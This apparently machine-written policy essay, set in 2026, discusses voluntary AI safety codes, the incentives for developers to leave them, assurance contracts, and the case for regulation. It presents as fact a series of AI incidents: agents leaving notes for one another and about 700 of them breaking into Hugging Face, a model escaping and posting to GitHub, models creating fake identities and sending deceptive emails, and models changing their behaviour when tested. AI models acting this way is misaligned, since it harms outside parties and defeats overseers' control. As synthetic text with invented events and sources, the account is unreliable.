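The US General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for many federal agencies, issued AI contract terms on 1 October 2026 that officials could use immediately (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Those terms could in principle require a supplier to pass an independent safety audit and keep passing it for the length of the contract. This would be easy to enforce because an agency can stop buying without proving a violation in court.

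A government can use purchasing terms for any aim. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to a draft of the same clause because of its "unbiased AI principles" and because it might exclude open-source AI. Purchasing terms can also push companies out of a code, as Republican politicians planned to do when they sought to use state contracts against the Net-Zero Banking Alliance. They are weak against a company that sells little to the government or whose model the government badly needs.

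Insurers can also make leaving expensive, as the nuclear industry's insurer did by covering only members of INPO. An AI insurer could charge outsiders more. Suppose a signatory has a 1% chance each year of causing $2 billion in damage and an outsider has a 2% chance. If the insurer charges 25% more than its expected losses, the signatory pays $25 million a year and the outsider pays $50 million.

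That difference in premiums might persuade a small developer, but a company with tens of billions in revenue could easily pay it or go without insurance. Insurers also have few past losses from which to estimate the risk of a rare disaster, which could cost more than any insurer or developer could pay. Nuclear operators had a further reason to cooperate because they owned their insurer, a mutual. If frontier developers insured one another, each would have a financial interest in its competitors' safety, but they would have to let competitors or a shared inspector see their controls.

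Liability terms can have a similar effect without insurance. A 2025 California bill, SB 813, proposed giving developers legal protection in injury lawsuits if state-approved private bodies had certified their models. A developer that gave up certification would lose that protection, which raises f_out. But a certified company would also pay less for its own accidents, so the protection has the same flaw as a discount on fines. It would be safer to presume that a certified company had taken reasonable care and let an injured person prove otherwise.

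### Promises that wait for rivals

In September 2026, within nine hours of one another, the four biggest AI developers endorsed slower development (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) noted that the proposals depended on companies acting together and partly on regulation. Competition, the wish for profit and opposition from President Trump were obstacles.

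One way to turn such a statement into a commitment is an assurance contract, which binds nobody until enough others have signed. On the fundraising site Kickstarter, for example, backers pay only if a project reaches its target. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that future AI agents that develop AI or run AI companies could make such commitments, agreeing not to build models above certain capabilities without adequate safeguards so long as others did the same.

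An assurance contract mainly lowers m, the loss a company takes by complying, because much of that loss comes from falling behind competitors who don't take the same precautions. If a company loses 10 by complying alone but only 4 when its rivals comply too, a loss of 4.5 from leaving is enough to keep it in. No case shows this working among AI developers, although Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all made some promises conditional on what competitors do.

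The number of companies required strongly affects whether a contract takes effect and how many exits it can survive. Suppose six developers are each 80% likely to sign, independently. If the contract needs all six, it takes effect only 26% of the time. If it needs five, it takes effect 66% of the time. But a minimum of five means one developer may stay outside and continue at full speed, and the contract must specify what happens when a company leaves. If all six sign, the contract stays in force after the first exit, but a second exit releases the remaining companies.

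The conditions also have to be clear. OpenAI's charter promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most human work) before OpenAI does, the company will stop competing with it. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) points out that the charter doesn't explain which projects qualify or how close they must be. OpenAI could therefore always say that the condition had not been met.

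The same paper discusses a proposal by Alaga and Schuett for a "mutual auditor". Each developer would sign a separate agreement with one auditor, who would test all their frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If any model failed, all the developers would pause certain work. This settles who checks the condition for pausing, and the developers wouldn't have to show one another their secrets. But a shared pause might breach antitrust law unless a law required it, so an assurance contract for pausing may still need legislation.

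### A rule in reserve

A legislature can decide in advance what will apply if a code fails, such as the automatic tax in Dawson and Segerson's example. This deters companies from leaving by making p_out × f_out larger and more certain. The example is theoretical, but the nuclear industry offers some practical support, because the regulator could already shut a plant when INPO's warnings had no effect.

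The United States has nothing comparable for frontier AI. The White House was considering whether to make its accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, but a company can discount a rule that nobody has written. Suppose following the code costs a company 10 and the rule would cost it 12. The company stays if the rule is certain to apply to any company that leaves, but if it thinks the chance is only 50%, the expected cost of leaving falls to 6 and it leaves.

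To deter companies from leaving a code, a rule held in reserve has to take effect when they leave. The EU's power to impose common rules for AI models depends on the text of its code, so companies could leave an excellent code without triggering that power. A rule could instead apply to each company as soon as it leaves or fails an audit. If one company's departure triggered the rule for everyone, the others would have a reason to press that company to stay, but the rule would also punish careful companies for a careless one's decision. Any rule held in reserve can also fail if a later government repeals it, which companies may hope and lobby for.

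### A model of pledges with penalties

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses game theory to study a pledge that punishes only signatories who break it. Two companies race to build a dominant AI product. In each round, a company either pays for safety precautions or skips them, and in the main example skipping them makes it 1.5 times as fast. The winner gets a large prize, which the two share if they tie. A company that skips precautions may suffer a disaster that destroys its gains.

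With these numbers, the companies earn more in total by taking risks if the chance of a disaster is below 33%. Above 78%, they tend to be careful without any pledge. Between 33% and 78%, they would be better off if both were careful, but competition pushes them to take risks.

Before the race, the two companies can promise each other to take precautions in every round. The promise takes effect only if both agree. A company that refuses can take risks without punishment, but if a company breaks its promise, the other company or an outside institution penalizes it by slowing it down. Han and colleagues calculated which strategies would spread in a population of 100 companies that tend to copy the most successful ones.

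Optional pledges generally led to less risk-taking in the middle range than punishment without pledges did. They also allowed more risk-taking in the low range, where it is beneficial in the model. Refusing to sign was a poor strategy in part of the middle range because companies willing to sign also took risks when their partner refused, so the partner couldn't exploit their caution. Punishment was weak enough for some companies to sign and cheat when it slowed the punisher as much as the cheat.

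The model's assumptions favor pledges. Cheating is always visible, and the full penalty cuts a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, half that of a careful company. No existing AI code can do anything like that. A company can't withdraw once the race has begun, so the model covers refusing to pledge and cheating, but not withdrawal.

The model's case for leaving honest outsiders alone depends on its assumption that a disaster harms only the company that took the risk. If a disaster also caused the public harm worth ten times the value of the prize, taking the risk would be worthwhile overall only when the chance of disaster was below about 3%, instead of 33%. Leaving outsiders alone may be reasonable for an ordinary product, but it is a bad rule for an AI model that could help cause a mass-casualty attack.

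### Wide membership or strict terms

If all of these deterrents were strong, no company could realistically leave, and the code would be voluntary only in name. Some people made this complaint about the disinformation code, and the EU's AI code may be moving the same way. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, says the AI Office now expects a provider either to sign the code or to comply with its three chapters "another way". A provider that has to match all three chapters can choose little except the method.

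Pressure on companies outside a code is harder to justify if the code goes beyond the law. The European Commission says the EU code creates no obligations beyond the AI Act. If so, the pressure enforces a law that elected legislators passed, and there is little to object to. If the code goes further, as Meta claims, officials who punish a refusal to sign are in effect making law without a vote. A fair arrangement would let a company use a different but equally safe method and challenge the officials' judgement in court, but it would not need to exempt the company from the safety duty.

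Softening a code until every developer is willing to stay can be a mistake, because a strict code with fewer members may reduce total risk more. Suppose ten developers pose equal risk. A strict code that reduces each member's risk by 60% but keeps only six of them cuts the total by 36%, while a weak code that reduces each member's risk by 10% and keeps all ten cuts it by 10%. But if the four that leave account for 90% of the total risk, the strict code cuts it by only 6%, and the weak code is better, provided those four comply with it.

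Short and Toffel's result on poor compliers suggests that the companies an organiser most wants to keep may be the least likely to do what they promised. Twitter was hardly complying with the disinformation code before it left, so its exit probably did little harm to safety, and the other signatories' terms stayed the same. The banking alliance relaxed its terms, but HSBC, Barclays and UBS still left, and Triodos left because of the change.

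Weak terms can also lead companies to do less for safety than they would have done anyway. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose model and another that adapts it for a particular use. It finds that a low minimum standard for the second company can lead the first to spend less on safety, because the first can leave the work to the second. The product can then be less safe than it would be with no rule. In other cases in the model, a well-chosen minimum leaves both companies better off and the product safer. These results concern binding rules, but a weak voluntary code could have the same effect if companies followed it.

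An organiser should therefore usually let a company leave if keeping it would mean weakening an important commitment for everyone. This is easiest to justify when a law still covers the company, when the company wasn't doing what the commitment requires anyway, and when customers and officials will notice that it has left. It is much riskier if the exit would release other companies from promises that depend on the company's membership, or if the code is the only reason that outside experts can test the company's models.

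Some disagreements don't force the organiser to choose between losing a company and dropping a commitment. If a commitment is badly designed, the organiser should fix it for everyone and explain why. If one company can't meet a good commitment yet, the organiser can give it a public extension with a firm end date, without changing the other signatories' duties. The EU's AI code already lets a company such as xAI sign a single chapter, which is more honest than signing the full code with no intention of following it. But if several large developers ask for an exception to the same safety test, the organiser should find out whether the test is flawed or merely expensive before deciding whether losing them is worse than dropping the test.

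## Whether voluntary arrangements are enough for public safety

A company's exit from a code matters most when its mistakes can hurt people outside the agreement. If a frontier model helped somebody make a biological weapon, most of the victims would have no contract with the developer and no say in any code it had signed. Voluntary arrangements have probably lowered this kind of risk, but I doubt they can lower it enough alone, because they don't bind companies that haven't signed and they let companies decide how much the public can check.

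### Harm to people outside the agreement

Suppose ten developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a severe accident each year. The chance of at least one accident in a year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. If nine of them sign a code and cut their risk to 0.1% while the tenth stays at 1%, the chance falls to 1 − (0.999⁹ × 0.99), or about 1.9%, and the tenth developer accounts for over half of the remaining risk.

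| What the developers do | Yearly chance of at least one severe accident |
|---|---|
| All ten carry on as before | 9.6% |
| Nine cut their risk to 0.5%, one carries on | 5.4% |
| Nine cut their risk to 0.1%, one carries on | 1.9% |
| All ten cut their risk to 0.1% | 1.0% |

Nobody has reliable estimates of the real figures. In the example, a code with nine good members removes four fifths of the risk, which would be an excellent result. But the remaining risk of 1.9% a year adds up to about 17% over ten years. Even if the nine members eliminated their own risk, the public would still face a 1% risk every year from the tenth company.

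The second row is closer to how signatories have behaved. If they do only part of what they promised, they cause most of the remaining risk, and making them comply would help much more than bringing in the outsider.

Legal liability normally gives a company a reason to prevent accidents, but a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a 1% yearly chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, but the developer expects to lose at most $1 billion a year, because it would be bankrupt after paying the first $100 billion. A safeguard that removed the risk for $3 billion a year would be well worth it for the public, but the company would be spending $3 billion to avoid an expected loss of $1 billion.

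### The case that voluntary measures fall short

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) argued that self-regulation was "unlikely to provide sufficient protection" against severe risks from frontier models. Its 24 authors included staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though they may not all have agreed with every claim.

They described three problems. First, dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, because some skills improve suddenly and nobody can test for everything a model might do. Second, users find ways around the safeguards after release. Third, models spread quickly. When Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMA model in 2023, users posted them online within a week.

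These problems make a voluntary code weaker than it would be for an ordinary product. A company may break a promise without knowing it, because its tests missed a dangerous ability. If one company outside the code releases a dangerous model's weights, the signatories can't undo the release, however careful they are with their own models.

Anderljung and colleagues wanted governments to help set safety standards, obtain information from developers and enforce compliance. For the most dangerous models, they considered licences, possibly for development as well as release. They compared this with the certificates that experimental aircraft need before test flights, and with American rules requiring laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens to register and accept inspections. Their main reasons for licensing development were that thieves can steal a model before its release and that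 a company's internal use of a model can also have large effects.

More recent arguments rely on what companies have done since. In 2025 Stelling and colleagues found that companies' safety frameworks generally didn't specify when the companies would pause, and Anthropic later dropped its promise to pause. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* compares company commitments with five other arrangements, including the EU's AI Act and US medical device regulation. It says the commitments are what govern the most capable models in practice, and that their design is the weakest of the six.

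It adds an argument that was less pressing in 2023. Recent models can detect that somebody is testing them and change their behaviour, so a company could publish all the information it has about a model and outsiders might still misjudge it. A regulator would have the same problem. One analyst did all the ratings, and six cases can't show whether the commitments are weak because the models are hard to oversee or because companies designed them to be weak. If companies designed them that way, a better code might fix part of the problem.

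### The case for voluntary measures

Companies can agree on a code much faster than legislators can pass a law. On 4 September 2026, state lawmakers from California, New York and Illinois called on the leading developers to form an industry-wide safety pact (KTVU, 2026, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*). One of them was Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, so at least one supporter of AI regulation also favors a voluntary pact. Six companies signed the White House Accord 25 days after the lawmakers' call. By contrast, none of the eleven AI bills that House committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

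Developers also know more about their models than officials do, and have sometimes shared that knowledge without being legally required to. OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. Outside testers examined GPT-5 for hacking, deception and the ability to plan laboratory work. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Together with Anthropic's protections against biological misuse, these steps are a decent record for companies that mostly faced no penalty for doing less.

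A company can apply a safety policy in every country where it works, while a national law is hard to enforce against developers that do no business in that country. The Seoul commitments included both American and Chinese developers, which no treaty on AI safety has done.

Writing rules too early is also risky. Anderljung and colleagues warned that it could lock in poor practices, burden safety research and strengthen the largest companies. For example, until recently, outside evaluators doing pre-release testing often tested only the finished model, and a law written in 2023 might well have made that the standard. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the models that broke into Hugging Face, because the trouble arose much earlier in development.

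These are good reasons to let companies and outside experts help write the technical rules and revise them often, but weaker reasons to let a developer ignore the rules. The case for leaving compliance voluntary depends more on whether companies tell the public about failures, let outsiders check their claims, and hold back even when doing so is expensive. The events of 2026 provide some evidence on all three.

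### Who found out about the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI models broke into Hugging Face during an internal OpenAI test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had switched off some of their usual safeguards to measure what they could do, and one of the models was an unreleased research prototype. Hugging Face had no part in the test, so the break-in was a small example of harm to an outsider, though no injuries were reported.

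Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack on its own systems. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it announced the breach on 16 July and told law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI identified its own models as the cause. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally, but Hugging Face had already begun containing the attack when the two companies' teams made contact.

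OpenAI researchers later traced the behaviour to early May, when agents (models that work on long tasks by themselves) began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). About 1,200 agents eventually found the notes, and 700 joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. OpenAI therefore had about two months in which it might have noticed the problem.

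At a hearing on 10 August, a California official said that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) notes that New York and Illinois define a reportable incident the same way. Even a mandatory report would need to include little more than the date and a short summary. The public would still not know how secure the test environment was, how long OpenAI took to notice or whether it had seen similar behaviour before.

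OpenAI decided how much of this to reveal. Hugging Face published a 23-page report in late July, while OpenAI offered seven bullet points (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). When pressed for more detail, OpenAI said that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, would assess the models' behaviour and publish their findings.

The voluntary system did some good here. OpenAI disclosed an incident that the law apparently didn't require it to report. A day earlier, it had disclosed a separate case of a model escaping and posting to GitHub, a site for sharing code. Anthropic and Meta soon revealed breaches of their own, though Meta's model hadn't escaped from a sealed environment, because a contractor had set up the test wrongly.

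OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack only after Hugging Face had announced it and gone to the police. Nobody can tell what OpenAI would have done if Hugging Face hadn't noticed the attack. KQED warned in July that other developers' silence didn't mean they'd had no similar incidents. Meta, one of the silent companies KQED listed, disclosed its breach about two weeks later.

Arnold and Llerena point out that a company that volunteers information invites more scrutiny than one that keeps quiet. A reporting law would reduce this disadvantage by making every developer report. They suggest the law should cover unexpected or revealing events even if nobody was hurt, and allow short initial reports so that staff can deal with the emergency first.

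### Outside assessors and what they can publish

Anthropic and OpenAI have since let outside assessors work inside the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Anthropic wants outsiders to see the evidence and publish their conclusions. It has given six METR employees company equipment, office space and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

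METR publishes its own findings, but Anthropic can remove confidential information, as it did from the November assessment of its research. METR could still say whether its findings depended on the redacted information, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, which is much better than not knowing that anything was removed.

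OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each has an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine their own training or controls, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo negotiated the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception.

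Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot because nobody forced OpenAI to run it, but notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House Accord without mentioning Altman's stronger promise of 12 September. If the pilot doesn't lead to fuller access, OpenAI will have replaced a demanding promise with an easier one in about two months, without announcing that it had withdrawn the first.

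Some critics think even Anthropic's version is inadequate. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, isn't independent enough and has only the authority that Anthropic lets it keep. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks don't have the power to remove their supervisors.

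Gyges goes too far in dismissing the arrangement, because an assessor without formal powers can still find a problem and tell the public. Anthropic would also look bad if it ended METR's access after a critical report. In the cost model, assessors raise p_in, the chance that someone catches a broken promise. But they do so only at companies that invite them, and a company with something to hide is unlikely to invite them.

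### Holding back when it is expensive

Companies have sometimes delayed their own work for safety. After the July incident, OpenAI paused some internal work on its Astra model until it could add stronger security controls. It said improving security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Anthropic's six-week delay is another example.

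Voluntary arrangements may soon face a harder test. On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were reportedly far more powerful than the companies' public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

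This is partly encouraging, since employees who worry openly can influence managers. But the report relies on insiders' accounts, and neither company has committed to stopping. A delay of weeks is also weak evidence that a company would give up a year's lead over its competitors. The people making that decision would have a lot to lose by stopping, and most of the people harmed by a wrong decision would have no say in it.

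The employees were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic said keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and the Hugging Face incident supports that view. A promise that applies only at release would leave the developer free to use a dangerous model for its own research, and outsiders might not know the model existed.

### Whether regulators can do better

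A law can bind a domestic developer that refuses to sign a code, but it is harder to enforce against foreign developers. If the tenth company in the earlier example worked abroad and ignored American law, the yearly risk would stay at 1.9% whether the other nine acted voluntarily or under legal orders. The law might still help by making the nine comply more fully. Getting the tenth to comply would require an international agreement, pressure from its own government, or control over something it needs, such as advanced chips.

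Governments don't always try to bring the developers they worry about into voluntary arrangements. Nolan reports that the White House's voluntary review of frontier models appears to leave out models with downloadable weights, which would exclude the main releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Some companies that make such models don't know whether they could submit one for review.

Officials can make technical mistakes too. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body with considerable expertise, reported that two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its own cybersecurity tests. The models created fake identities and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off important safeguards, and it is now adding network controls and live monitoring. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions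 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The institute said the actions came from a few connected behaviours rather than 19 separate incidents.

Anderljung and colleagues expected a different problem, in which an agency with too little expertise depends on the industry for information and may come to serve the industry's interests. They recommended hiring specialists, involving many interest groups and making former officials wait before working for companies they had regulated. The small size of the EU's evaluation unit suggests that the staffing problem is real.

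Secrecy can also make a regulator's work worse. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy nonprofit, said of the unpublished White House framework, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that generally favours lighter regulation, objected to a "de facto licensing regime" negotiated in private. Published rules would serve both better, though they want different amounts of regulation.

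Still, a regulator can improve on a voluntary code without understanding models better than their developers do. It can require a company to hand over test results, penalize it for refusing, and hire outside specialists to read the results. An assessor who works by invitation can hire specialists but can't force a company to share its results or penalize it for refusing.

### What bills in Congress would add

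Members of Congress have introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). A few would make parts of the voluntary codes legally binding.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026, is the most developed of these. It would require safety frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments, with duties that vary by developer size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Its sponsors drew it from the Great American AI Act, the broader draft that would suspend some state laws for three years (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). A narrower House bill would make developers report their models' dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require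 Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026).

Anthropic has circulated its own bill. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

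| Proposal | What it would add to a voluntary code | Main weakness or objection |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Audits by licensed assessors, incident reports and duties for developers that never signed | National standards could replace stricter state rules |
| House reporting bill | A duty to report dangerous capabilities | A report doesn't make a model safer unless somebody acts on it |
| Senate draft | A duty of care and a federal power to block unsafe models | It would override state AI laws |
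| Anthropic's bill | Outside evaluators and a way to block a model through the courts | Evaluators need no licence, and the government must prove an imminent catastrophic risk |

Licensing evaluators affects how far their audits can be trusted. Suppose each evaluator independently has a 50% chance of approving a weak safety plan. A company that has to accept one evaluator gets approval half the time. If it can privately consult five and hire the most favourable, the chance that at least one would approve is 97% (1 − 0.5⁵). Licensing alone doesn't stop companies from doing this, but it lets the government remove evaluators who approve everything.

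The power to block a model also depends on what officials know. Anthropic's proposed test would protect developers from arbitrary decisions, which is reasonable given how much a delay can cost. But the government would have to prove that a catastrophe was imminent, and the developer would hold most of the evidence. If officials had seen the agents' notes in May, they would probably have had grounds for an inspection but not for a court order. A blocking power would therefore work better if developers had to report warning signs and if short delays required less proof than permanent bans.

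A federal law would not necessarily be stricter than the current mix of codes and state laws. If Congress passed only a reporting requirement and overrode SB 53, developers would have to tell officials more about dangerous models, but they would no longer risk California's fines for breaking their own safety frameworks.
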